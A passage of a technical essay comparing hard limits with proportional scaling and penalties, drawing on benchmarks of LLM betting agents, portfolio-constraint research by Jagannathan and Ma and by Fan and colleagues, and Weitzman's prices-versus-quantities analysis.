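| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Six of the 25 runs lost the whole bankroll and three made a profit. A person with two years of experience building football models and a week to prepare made 5.1% from 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, a strategy of this kind would lose money in 38% of seasons, so one good season is weak evidence of skill.

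The agents often made their largest errors on the bets that looked best to them. Three teams had just been promoted from a lower division, and one of them, Luton, had no Premier League matches in the data. On the opening day, one Claude Opus 4.6 run gave Burnley, another promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. If the forecast had been right, the bet would have made an average profit of £2.21 per pound staked. The agent was using quarter Kelly, which called for 7.9% of its bankroll, and it staked £17. It also bet £11 on two other outcomes of the same match and lost all three bets.

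A 2% cap would have limited the Burnley stake to £4.40. Fractional Kelly would have needed a fraction of about one-sixteenth to do the same, which would have been far too small for ordinary bets. The agent recovered by rebuilding its model to blend its own predictions with the bookmaker's, and its bankroll rose from a low of £135 to £219.

Some agents noticed that such edges were false. In one GLM-5 run, the agent worked out that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data, and added a rule never to bet on Luton matches. It kept betting on the other two promoted teams, Burnley and Sheffield United, although its model had a similar problem with them. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of handling promoted teams.

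### Staking rules that agents know but do not follow

In one run, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct staking function that returned a quarter of the Kelly stake, or zero if the bet had no edge. The agent never called the function. It had begun to format its commands incorrectly, and about fifty in a row failed. One malformed command then placed £251, or 98% of the remaining bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

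The betting tool accepted any stake up to the whole bankroll. If it had refused stakes above 2%, this bet could have lost at most about £5. The quarter-Kelly rule had no effect because it was in a program that the agent did not run. A cap in the same program would have failed too, so this example is partly about where a rule is placed.

A fair comparison would put both rules in the betting tool, where the cap is much easier to enforce because checking it takes only the stake and the balance. To enforce fractional Kelly, the tool would also need the agent's forecast, which a malformed command doesn't contain. The tool could instead multiply every order by a quarter, but the accidental bet would still have taken 24.5% of the bankroll.

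But a limit on each bet would not have been enough, because the tool allowed several bets on the same match. Fifty faulty commands, each staking 2% of the remaining balance, would have staked 64% of the bankroll. In a Gemini 3.1 Pro run, the agent placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, totalling 38% of its bankroll. A 2% cap on each bet would still have allowed 26%. A limit on the total staked per matchday would have prevented both outcomes.

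Grady and colleagues found seven runs in which the agent wrote Kelly code but never used it when betting, and nine in which it used neither Kelly nor any other principled staking rule. One Kimi run overrode its own calculation and staked everything on its last bet. GPT-5.4 had the best average return, even though it discussed Kelly staking at length and then mostly staked a flat percentage of its bankroll, usually between 4% and 8%. A flat percentage gives up the benefit of betting more on better opportunities, but it also prevents an absurd forecast from leading to a very large stake.

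The limit has to shrink with the bankroll. One Gemini run went bankrupt after staking £10 on every bet, 4.5% of its starting bankroll. As the bankroll shrank, £10 became a larger share of it. Staking a fixed percentage would have reduced the bet after each loss.

One agent, a run of Claude Opus 4.6, used quarter Kelly, capped its own stakes at 8% of its bankroll, kept to the cap, and made 21.5%. It had good reason to be cautious, although it didn't know it. Its test on past data had reported a return of 9,858% because the model's training data included the answers. Grady and colleagues attribute the profit to the conservative stakes, but the run does not show how much the cap contributed. With quarter Kelly, an 8% cap reduces a stake only when full Kelly would bet more than 32% of the bankroll. The cap would have allowed the 7.9% stake on Burnley.

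### How much better staking could have helped

Grady and colleagues blame the losses mainly on forecasts that were worse than the market's. The models with the least accurate forecasts lost the most. The odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who picked at random would have lost about 5% of each stake on average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro placed an average of 360 bets per season and lost 66% of its money. By a rough calculation, a 2% cap on stakes could have cut that loss to about one-third. A bettor who places 360 even-money bets with an edge of −5% and stakes 2% each time ends with a median of 65% of her starting wealth. To avoid the loss, she would have to find better bets or almost stop betting. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays.

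Agents that kept updating their strategy did much better. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6% and static ones 70.0%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of adapting, because several of the adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which forecast best anyway. The most profitable Claude run never updated its model during the season. The only Gemini run that retrained its model made 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But the retrained run also staked only a small fraction of the Kelly amount, so it is unclear whether the retraining or the small stakes made the difference.

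More accurate forecasts don't guarantee a profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* describes a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market. The paper also gives an example with three possible outcomes. The market's probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, the forecaster's are 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster's squared error is slightly smaller than the market's, but if she bets full Kelly, she loses 28% of her wealth on average.

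Half Kelly would lose 14%, and no positive fraction of Kelly would make a profit. The paper instead proposes trading each contract in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price, which gives a positive expected profit here. Kelly in effect divides that difference by the price, so it takes larger positions on outcomes with low market prices. Across thousands of AI forecasts, the paper found that better accuracy reliably led to profit only under rules derived in this way from accuracy measures. A month of trading with real money on the exchange Kalshi also gave encouraging results, though that is a short trial.

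### Confidence and the size of the stake

A designer could in principle use an agent's stated confidence to decide how far to scale down its stakes. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven language models on prediction markets open in February 2026. The models gave each trade a confidence score between 0 and 1. Their average scores were all between 0.81 and 0.87, but the share of trades they got right ranged from 43% to 75%. If one reads the scores as probabilities, the least accurate models were about twice as confident as they should have been.

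The scores also varied little between subjects. Scores from three of the better models stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 in every category, although the models made money on politics and lost heavily on cryptocurrencies. Scaling every stake by the same fraction cannot correct this, because the same confidence score should lead to a larger stake in politics than in cryptocurrencies.

Still, the scores contained some information. The benchmark set each stake at $10 times the confidence score and discarded trades with scores below 0.6. All seven models did better with these stakes than with equal ones, by 0.9 to 6.5 percentage points. In the 58 trades that Wang and colleagues replayed, stakes proportional to the estimated edge did far worse than equal stakes. The two results need not conflict, because confidence is different from edge. A trader who is 90% sure of an outcome that the market prices at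 88% has little edge. The benchmark's rules also kept every stake between $6 and $10, so a losing trade with a high confidence score cost at most two-thirds more than one with a low score.

Only two of the seven models made money, with returns of 17.6% and 6.2%. A few very large wins on unlikely outcomes contributed heavily to these returns. The average profit per trade was 1% to 2% of its standard deviation, so with about 5,100 predictions per model, the average was less than two standard errors above zero. Cheng and colleagues found that returns fell as they raised the base stake from $10 to $1,000, because larger orders used up the best prices, the same problem that led Benter to limit his bets.

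Language models are sometimes underconfident. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and to bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. For all four, the outcome they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. Part of this may be luck, because favourites also won more often than the odds implied. None of the models had a lower squared error than the market.

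The four models chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, but their betting returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%. Much of the difference came from how they staked. Grok, which had the best return, bet more when it was more confident (correlation 0.85). Claude Opus 4.8, which had the worst, tended to bet more when it was less confident. It looked for outcomes that the market had underpriced, and 58% of its bets went against the favourite, losing 24% overall. The rules and its own small stakes, averaging $21, kept its total loss to $275. Ding and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results cover only 104 matches from one tournament.

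Claude's results fit the optimizer's curse. The curse can hurt even a well-calibrated bettor, because under the Kelly rule she bets where her forecast exceeds the market's.

### Newer models under an enforced cap

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JockeyBench*, measured this effect in tests that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026. They asked 29 language models to forecast 324 Japanese horse races from early 2024. In the main test, the agents wrote forecasting programs without seeing the odds. The benchmark then staked the smaller of the full Kelly amount and 1% of the bankroll at the start of the day, so an agent could not forget or override the cap.

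Each of the 29 models lost money on average over its five runs. GPT-6 Astra lost 3.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 21.2% and the worst model lost 67.5%. Only 13 of the 145 runs made a profit. The strongest models forecast better than a statistical baseline trained on more than 20,000 races, but the racing authority keeps about 20% of the money bet. This makes it much harder to profit than in the Premier League test, so readers cannot tell from the two sets of returns whether agents have become better bettors.

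The benchmark's cap limited 96% of the bets to 1% of the bankroll. A cap this tight discards almost all of the agent's beliefs about the size of its edge, which in this case were often badly wrong. Xie and colleagues compared forecasts from the agents' programs with the models' direct forecasts for nine of the models. For all nine, both methods overestimated the chance of winning on the bets that the Kelly rule selected.

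The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecasting each race directly. Over all races, it gave its top picks a 17.9% chance of winning on average, and 22.1% of them won. On the bets the Kelly rule selected, it predicted 17.5% on average, but only 7.2% won. A designer who had tuned the fraction to the model's overall calibration would have concluded that the forecasts were too cautious and might have raised the stakes.

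To see what this error can cost, suppose all the selected bets pay 10 times the stake. With a predicted 17.5% chance of winning, full Kelly stakes 8.3% of wealth and half Kelly stakes half that. If the true chance is 7.2%, median wealth after 100 bets is about 2% of the starting amount under full Kelly, 19% under half Kelly and 73% under a 1% cap. The cap prevents most of the loss, but the bettor still loses money because the bets have a negative expected return.

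Even a 1% cap on single bets allowed large losses, because the agents could bet on about 32 races a day. Losing the maximum bet on every race would have cost them almost a third of their bankroll in one day. A limit on the total staked each day, such as 5% of the bankroll, would have restrained them much more.

Xie and colleagues also ran a better test of adaptation than the Premier League comparison. They let each agent revise its forecasting program after every race day, and ran a frozen copy of its first program on the same races. Revising made no significant difference for any of the top nine models. Among the others, seven improved and three got worse. Most of the gains came from correcting overconfidence, which an agent can do by scaling its forecasts. One Kimi-K3 run lowered the average probability of its top picks from 53.9% to 29.3% without changing any of the picks, and its forecast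 score rose from 0.09 to 0.38. Giving every horse the same chance would score zero. The models that got worse had mostly reacted to noise, since a single day provided only 24 to 36 results.

In a separate test, the researchers showed five of the models the odds shortly before each race. The models' forecasts then ranged from almost as accurate as the market's to very slightly more accurate. None of the final programs used the horses' past results, and most kept the market's ranking. Agents that forecast this way avoid the largest errors but have almost no edge over the market.

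## Limits on portfolio weights and why wrong limits can help

A bettor can judge each bet by itself, but an investor who spreads her wealth over hundreds of stocks must also estimate how they move together. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz set out the standard way to choose a portfolio. The investor estimates each stock's average return and the covariance of each pair of stocks, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. She then chooses the weights, the fractions of her wealth to put in each stock, that give the lowest variance for the average return she wants.

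Average returns are very hard to estimate, so many researchers leave them out and look for the portfolio with the lowest variance of all. If S is the estimated covariance matrix and w the list of weights, which must sum to 1, the estimated variance is w′Sw. The weights that minimize it are

w = S⁻¹1 / (1′S⁻¹1),

where 1 stands for a list of ones. Some of these weights may be negative. A negative weight means a short sale, in which the investor borrows a stock, sells it, and gains if its price falls. The sale also raises money, so she can put more than 100% of her wealth into other stocks.

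### How small errors become large positions

Suppose two stocks each have a volatility, or standard deviation of annual returns, of 20%, and a correlation of 0.95. The portfolio with the lowest volatility holds half of each and has a volatility of 19.7%. An investor who estimates the volatilities at 21% and 19% would instead put 141% of her wealth in the second stock and −41% in the first. She expects a volatility of 18.8% but gets 20.6%, which is another case of the optimizer's curse, this time applied to risk instead of profit. Because the two stocks are such close substitutes, a short position in one seems to cancel most of the risk of the other, so the optimizer takes a large position based on a small difference in volatility that does not exist.

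An investor choosing among 500 stocks must estimate about 125,000 variances and covariances. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, put the available history at about 900 months of returns for each stock, which gives fewer than four observations per estimate. If the investor uses fewer months than she has stocks, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and she can find portfolios that appear to have no risk.

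### A ban on short sales as a correction to the estimates

Many funds forbid short sales, which limits each portfolio weight to between 0 and 1. Investors who imposed this ban often ended up with less risk, even though it may well exclude the true best portfolio. In 1992 Richard Green and Burton Hollifield gave a reason to think that portfolio may contain large short positions. Most stocks follow the market, some more strongly than others, so an investor can cancel much of the market's risk by buying stocks that follow it weakly and shorting those that follow it strongly.

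Jagannathan and Ma, whose article appeared in a journal in 2003, explained how a wrong limit can help. They proved that the best portfolio under the ban is also the best unrestricted portfolio for an adjusted covariance matrix with entries

Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ.

Here λᵢ measures how strongly the ban binds on stock i, and is zero for every stock the investor holds. The formula calls for short sales of stocks with high estimated covariances. The ban lowers the highest estimates, which are also the most likely to be too high. A ceiling on each weight raises estimates that look unusually low.

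In the two-stock example, the ban puts everything in the second stock, whose true volatility is 20.0%. The implied adjustment lowers the first stock's volatility from 21% to 20.1%, almost exactly its true value. It also moves the covariance slightly further from its true value, so the correction helps but is crude.

The ban on short positions helps more when the error is larger. If the investor had estimated the first stock's volatility at 25%, the unrestricted formula would have produced a short position of 108% of her wealth and a true volatility of 22.1%. With the ban, the true volatility would still have been 20.0%. A tuned rule that moves the weights halfway back to equal ones gives 20.0% for the smaller error and 20.4% for the larger. As with bets, the two restraints do equally well on a moderate error, and the fixed limit does better on a large one.

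Jagannathan and Ma's second proposition is that, for normally distributed returns, the adjusted matrix is the most likely one under which the best portfolio would obey the limits. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected the proof in *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, because the original worked for a short-sale ban but not for a ban combined with ceilings. The missing term lowers every variance and covariance by the same amount. This does not change which portfolio is best, so both propositions still hold.

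### Results on 500 stocks

Jagannathan and Ma used American stocks to test the ban on short selling. Each April from 1968 to 1998, they drew 500 large companies at random, estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, and held the resulting portfolio for a year. They compared several estimates of the covariance matrix. The sample matrix is calculated directly from past returns. A one-factor model assumes that stocks move together only because they all follow the market. A shrinkage estimate by Olivier Ledoit is a weighted average of these two matrices, with the weight chosen from the data. The table gives the volatility of the portfolios over the year they were held.

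| Covariance estimate | No limit | No short sales | No short sales, at most 2% per stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, monthly returns | no unique solution | 12.43% | 12.85% |
| One-factor model | 11.69% | 12.62% | 12.50% |
| Ledoit's shrinkage | 10.76% | 12.29% | 12.43% |
| Sample, daily returns | 10.64% | 12.34% | 12.28% |

An equal-weighted portfolio of the same stocks had a volatility of 17.48%. Once the investor bans short sales, the choice of estimate makes almost no difference, which surprised Jagannathan and Ma. But tuned shrinkage without a ban (first column) had 1.7 points less risk than the ban with the crude estimate, and adding the ban to shrinkage increased its risk.

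A plain average of the sample matrix and the one-factor matrix gave 10.34%, slightly better than the result with the weight that Ledoit's method calculated from the data. Jagannathan and Ma suspected that the calculated weight had a large sampling error of its own.

A wrong limit helps only while the errors it prevents are larger than the one it introduces. Jagannathan and Ma simulated stocks that resembled those on the New York Stock Exchange, where the true best portfolio included short sales. With 300 stocks and 360 months of data, banning short sales cut the risk of the sample-matrix portfolio by 25%. With unlimited data, the ban raised the risk by 79%. The ban stopped helping at about 450 months of data for 300 stocks and 120 months for 30.

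### A bound on the damage from estimation errors

A ban on short sales is a special case of a limit on gross exposure, the sum of the absolute values of the portfolio weights. In *Vast Portfolio Selection With Gross-Exposure Constraints*, Fan, Zhang and Yu (2012) limit this sum to a number c. Setting c = 1 bans short sales. With c = 3, an investor with $100 can buy stocks worth up to $200 and short stocks worth up to $100.

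Let a be the largest error in any entry of the estimated covariance matrix. The error in a portfolio's estimated variance is the sum, over all pairs of stocks, of wᵢwⱼ times the error in that pair's entry. Each of those errors is at most a in size, so the whole sum is at most

a × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)² ≤ ac².

This gives a guarantee for the portfolio the investor actually chooses, in three steps:

1. Its true variance is at most its estimated variance plus ac².
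2. Its estimated variance is no higher than that of any other portfolio within the limit, including the one that is truly best, because she chose it for having the lowest.
3. The truly best portfolio's estimated variance is at most its true variance plus ac².

Her portfolio's true variance therefore exceeds the best available within the limit by at most 2ac².

Suppose the largest error is 0.002 in units of annual variance. The variance of her portfolio can then exceed that of the best portfolio within the limit by at most 0.004 at c = 1 and 0.036 at c = 3. If the best portfolio without short sales has a volatility of 10%, hers has at most 11.8%. If the best portfolio at c = 3 has a volatility of 7%, hers could be as high as 20.2%. The looser limit allows a better portfolio but gives her much less assurance of finding one close to it.

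The proof holds whatever the source of the errors, including noise, a wrong structure or a change in the market after the data end, which is unusual for a result of this kind. But the investor does not know a, and realistic values make the guarantee very weak. For 500 stocks with volatilities of 30% and a year of daily returns, sampling noise alone would probably make the largest error about 0.025, and the two guarantees in the example would become 24% and 67%. The bound explains why tighter limits make estimates more trustworthy, but it is too loose to use for choosing c. It is more useful for showing that the number of stocks matters little. Under Fan and colleagues' assumptions about the data, the largest error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 500 stocks to 2,000 raises it by about a tenth.

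The bound also compares her portfolio only with others inside the limit, so it leaves out what she loses if the best portfolio lies outside it. Fan and colleagues simulated 100 stocks with a known covariance matrix. The best portfolio allowed had a volatility of 8.1% at c = 1 and 4.9% at c = 2. Because there was no estimation error, the whole difference came from the ban on short sales at c = 1.

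### Why some short selling beats a total ban

As c rises, the best available portfolio improves but the errors do more harm, so an intermediate limit should work best. Fan and colleagues found this with 600 American stocks from 2003 to 2007. They re-estimated the covariances every month from two years of daily returns.

| Limit c | Sample matrix | Factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no short sales) | 9.28% | 9.08% |
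| 2 | 8.20% | 8.31% |
| 3 | 8.43% | 8.65% |
| 4 | 8.94% | 8.66% |
| 6 | 10.51% | 8.66% |
| 8 | 12.20% | 8.66% |

With the sample matrix, all of the limits from 2 to 4 did better than a total ban, so an investor would not have needed to choose c precisely. With the factor model, which has far fewer parameters, the portfolio stopped changing at about c = 4 and never became dangerous. This evidence comes from five fairly calm years that ended before the 2008 financial crisis.

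Fan and colleagues suggest choosing c by trying several values on held-out past data. A limit chosen this way is partly tuned to that data, so like a tuned fraction, it can be wrong if conditions change.

Limits are less useful when the estimates are better. Fan and colleagues also used 100 ready-made portfolios of many stocks each as the assets. Noise in single stocks largely cancels out in such portfolios, so their covariances are easier to measure. The ban gave a volatility of 10.14%, no limit gave 7.82%, and c = 3 gave 7.13%.

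### Shrinking each part of the estimate separately

Ledoit and the statistician Michael Wolf developed covariance shrinkage into a family of methods. N stocks can form N uncorrelated combinations, whose variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In a sample matrix, the smallest eigenvalues tend to be too small and the largest too large. Minimizing variance puts most of the money into the combinations with the smallest estimated variances, which are the most underestimated. Linear shrinkage pulls all the eigenvalues towards their average by the same proportion, while nonlinear shrinkage calculates a separate adjustment for each.

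Zhao, Ledoit and Jiang (2021), in *Risk Reduction and Efficiency Increase in Large Portfolios*, compared nonlinear shrinkage with limits on gross exposure. They used the 1,000 largest suitable American stocks, based each estimate on five years of daily returns, and measured results from 1986 to 2018.

| Estimate | No limit | c = 2 | c = 1.6 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix | 13.54% | 9.27% | 9.37% | 10.94% |
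| Nonlinear shrinkage | 8.81% | 9.13% | 9.41% | 10.98% |

Shrinkage without a limit did best. Zhao and colleagues explain that a limit has one adjustable number, while nonlinear shrinkage has one for each stock and sets them all from the data. Ledoit helped invent nonlinear shrinkage, but its advantage is modest anyway. The c = 2 limit alone achieved 90% of shrinkage's reduction in risk, or 77% with 500 stocks.

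*Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (Ammon and Heinz, 2026) similarly found that adding limits to shrinkage raised volatility. In tests on members of the S&P 500 index from 1990 to February 2025, nonlinear shrinkage gave a volatility of 11.44% without limits, 13.08% without short sales, and 12.01% with gross exposure limited to 1.6, each weight to 5% and monthly trading to 30% of the portfolio. Equal weights gave 18.56%. These figures leave out trading costs, which would narrow the gap because the unrestricted portfolio traded about six times as much each month as the one without short sales.

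### Equal weights against optimized portfolios

With N stocks, the tightest possible cap is 1/N of the portfolio per stock, which forces the investor to hold equal weights whatever her model predicts. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal weighting with 14 optimized rules on seven datasets and found that none of the 14 was consistently better. They calculated that an investor using the basic mean-variance method to choose among 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights.

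DeMiguel and colleagues judged the rules on return as well as risk, and many of their rules estimated average returns. Their findings can therefore differ from the results on risk alone, where equal weights did far worse than any optimized portfolio. A common measure that combines return and risk is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest rate divided by the volatility. In Ammon and Heinz's data, equal weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.54 and nonlinear shrinkage 0.58. The ratios were close because the equal-weighted portfolio was riskier but also earned more. Differences this small are hard to tell from luck. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), which also found equal weights hard to beat, calculated that its 348 months of data could not detect differences smaller than about 0.1 to 0.15.

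*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites research finding that errors in average returns cost an investor roughly ten times as much as comparable errors in variances. The table gives Sharpe ratios from Jagannathan and Ma's results for 25 ready-made stock portfolios, which show how the two kinds of restraint perform under such errors. A tangency portfolio is the one with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio, so unlike a minimum-variance portfolio, it depends on estimates of average returns.

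| Portfolio and estimate | No limit | No short sales |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance, sample matrix | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Minimum variance, Ledoit's shrinkage | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Tangency, sample matrix | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Tangency, Ledoit's shrinkage | −0.12 | 0.44 |

Equal weights scored 0.41. The ban made minimum-variance portfolios worse, as expected when the covariances are easy to measure, but it prevented extreme volatility in tangency portfolios. The unrestricted tangency portfolio based on shrinkage had a standard deviation of 1,851% per month, mostly because of a few months with extreme positions. Shrinkage had corrected the covariances but not the average returns, where the serious errors were.

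Shrinkage can also deal with average returns if the investor applies it to the weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that pulling optimized weights towards equal ones helps most over short horizons, where noise is severe. Optimized weights become more competitive over longer horizons.

### When limits and shrinkage perform alike

When noise in the covariances is the main problem, a moderate or tight limit gives results similar to those of covariance shrinkage, so adding shrinkage to the limit helps little. In Zhao and colleagues' test, shrinking the matrix lowered volatility by only 0.14 points at c = 2 and made no real difference at c = 1. *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios* (2019) likewise found mostly small differences between estimates under a short-sale ban.

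Better information helps even when short sales are banned. Volatility rises and falls over time, but both the sample matrix and ordinary shrinkage treat it as constant. When Ammon and Heinz forecast each stock's volatility month by month, their best portfolio without short sales had a volatility of 9.60%, against 13.08% with nonlinear shrinkage alone. Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* that portfolios without short sales can remain sensitive to errors in the covariances.

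The two restraints differ most when the covariances change in a way that could not have been predicted from past data. Zhao and colleagues' unrestricted shrinkage portfolio had an average gross exposure of about 3.9 times the investor's wealth. By Fan and colleagues' bound, an unforeseen error of a given size could add about 15 times as much variance to this portfolio as to one without short sales. Limiting gross exposure to twice the investor's wealth would have cut that potential added variance by nearly three-quarters, and the limit raised volatility over those 33 years only from 8.81% to 9.13%.

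## Fixed limits compared with fixed penalties

An investment firm that wants its traders to keep their gross exposure below twice their capital can forbid them to exceed that limit, or it can charge them for each unit of exposure and let them choose the amount. The charge is a penalty, a cost per unit that the agent subtracts from its objective. Traders will still take a large position if they expect the gain to outweigh the charge. Pollution taxes are penalties too, and penalties are also common in machine learning, where developers often penalize a model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself.

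### A limit and a penalty that give the same action

Suppose an agent chooses an amount x of some activity and estimates the benefit as ax − ½kx². The first unit is worth about a, and each further unit is worth k less than the one before. With no limit or penalty, the agent chooses a/k. With a limit c below that, it chooses c. With a penalty of t per unit, it maximizes ax − ½kx² − tx and chooses (a − t)/k. A designer who knows a and k can therefore set t = a − kc, and the agent will choose c.

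The approximate growth formula for an even-money bet has this form, where a is the edge and k is 1. For a bettor with a 4% edge, either a limit of 2% of wealth or a penalty of 0.02 per unit staked gives a stake of 2%.

The same is true of convex problems in general, where an action midway between two others gives at least the average of their benefits and uses at most the average of their exposures. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state the result for any number of variables and limits in *Position*. The right penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the designer loosened the limit slightly. The λᵢ in Jagannathan and Ma's adjusted covariance matrix are such multipliers.

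The two restraints give different actions once the agent's estimate changes. If a rises by d, the limited action stays at c and the penalized action rises by d/k. The table shows the bettor's stakes at different estimated edges, with the restraints held fixed.

| Estimated edge | Penalty of 0.02 | Half Kelly | 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 2% |

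A flat penalty reduces every stake by the same amount. It rules out the smallest bets but barely reduces the largest, so it is a poor defence against an overconfident model. Halving the stake is equivalent to adding a penalty that grows with the square of the stake. A bettor who subtracts a further ½x² from her objective, where x is the stake, stakes half as much as she otherwise would.

### Choosing the penalty in practice

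In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty that gives the same action as the limit. Ramirez and colleagues use the example of minimizing cos x for angles between 0° and 90°, with sin x capped at some level. If that level is 0.5, the answer is 30°. Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of c × sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0°, which is needlessly strict. No value of c gives 30°, because the penalized objective is always lowest at one end of the range.

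Machine learning problems are rarely convex, and a suitable penalty can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then tried a method that adjusts the penalty during training to reach the 70% target. It hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and classified 84% of cases correctly, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that met the requirement by the smallest margin. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good fixed penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a similar problem in a simulated robot task. With a penalty of 1 the robot ignored the safety cost, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

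These experiments are about reaching a known target and do not test what happens when the agent's estimates are wrong. A model that meets a limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that penalties may suit softer preferences better.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Economists have studied the choice between limits and penalties mainly in pollution control. In the standard analysis, Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a regulator must give a firm either a quantity to produce or a price, in which case the firm chooses its own quantity. With full information the two are equivalent, for the reason given above. Weitzman assumed that the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs but the firm eventually learns them, by trial and error if necessary. The uncertainty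 shifts the firm's marginal cost curve up or down without changing its slope, and it is independent of any uncertainty about the benefit to society.

If σ² is the variance of marginal cost, C″ the rate at which marginal cost rises and B″ the (negative) rate at which society's marginal benefit changes, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

In Weitzman's model the good is something desirable, such as clean air. For a factory that gains from polluting, C″ becomes k, the rate at which its marginal benefit from emissions falls. B″ becomes −h, where h is the rate at which the marginal harm rises. The advantage of a penalty over a fixed quantity is then

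Δ = σ²(k − h)/(2k²).

A fixed quantity does better when h is greater than k, meaning that marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal benefit flattens.

For example, suppose the first unit of emissions is worth either 8 or 12 to a factory, with equal probability, and k = 1. The factory knows which, but the regulator does not. The total harm from x units is ½hx².

| | Harm rises slowly (h = ¼) | Harm rises steeply (h = 4) |
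|---|---|---|
| Best fixed quantity | 8 | 2 |
| Best fixed penalty per unit | 2 | 8 |
| Emissions under the penalty | 6 or 10 | 0 or 4 |
| Ideal emissions | 6.4 or 9.6 | 1.6 or 2.4 |
| Average net benefit, fixed quantity | 40 | 10 |
| Average net benefit, fixed penalty | 41.5 | 4 |

Under the penalty, the factory emits more when emissions are worth more to it. This response is almost ideal when harm rises slowly, but five times too large when harm rises steeply. Weitzman gives the example of a river that is just clean enough for swimming, where a little more pollution does much more damage.

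Weitzman thought that prices could be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities. Δ is large and negative whenever h is large or k is close to zero, but it is large and positive only when both are close to zero and k is greater than h. Weitzman also found that the advantage shifts towards quantities in two cases that matter for an agent with a wrong model. The regulator may be unsure how strongly the firm responds to a price, or the harm per unit may tend to be high when the benefit per unit is high. An agent whose score omits some harm may be in the second case, because the actions with the highest scores can be the ones that do the most damage.

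The case for prices over fixed limits is stronger when there are many firms whose costs vary independently, because their responses partly cancel out in the total. If their costs move together, they behave like a single large firm. Traders who all rely on the same faulty model would be close to behaving this way.

### When part of the response is error

The firm in Weitzman's paper responds to true information about its own costs, while an agent with a wrong model responds to its estimates, so part of its response is error. The following extension to such an agent is not in Weitzman's paper.

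Suppose the agent's estimate of its marginal benefit varies around the correct average with variance v, and let R be the share of v that is real information. If the true values have variance s² and the agent adds independent noise with variance τ², then v = s² + τ² and R = s²/(s² + τ²), the same fraction that gave the best scaling for bets. When the estimate is d above average, the true value is on average only Rd above it, but under a fixed penalty the agent raises its activity by the full d/k. On average this gains Rv/k from using the information and loses (k + h)v/(2k²) from varying the activity. The advantage of the penalty over the best fixed quantity is therefore

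(v/k) × [R − (1 + h/k)/2].

A fixed penalty beats a fixed quantity only if R is greater than (1 + h/k)/2. When R is 1, this is Weitzman's rule. When harm rises in a straight line, so that h is zero, the penalty is better only if more than half of the variance in the agent's estimates is real information. Full Kelly betting has the same threshold of one half. When h is at least as large as k, the penalty is no better even if the estimates are perfect.

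In the factory example with h = ¼, the penalty does better than the fixed quantity only if R is greater than 0.625. Suppose the factory's estimate of the value of its emissions is off by 1, up or down with equal probability. The true values have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so R is 0.8. Emissions under the penalty are 5, 7, 9 or 11, and the average net benefit is 40.9, compared with 40 under the fixed quantity. If the estimate is off by 2 instead, R is 0.5. Emissions are then 4, 8 or 12 and the average net benefit falls to 39, so the regulator would do better to fix the quantity.

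### A response scaled to the reliability of the estimates

A flat penalty and a fixed quantity are extreme choices, since the agent responds fully to its estimate under one and not at all under the other. The designer could instead let the agent make a fraction λ of the response it would make under the flat penalty. The best fraction is

λ = R/(1 + h/k),

and the advantage over a fixed quantity is then R²v/(2(k + h)), which is never negative. If the designer knows R, there is no reason in this model to fix the quantity.

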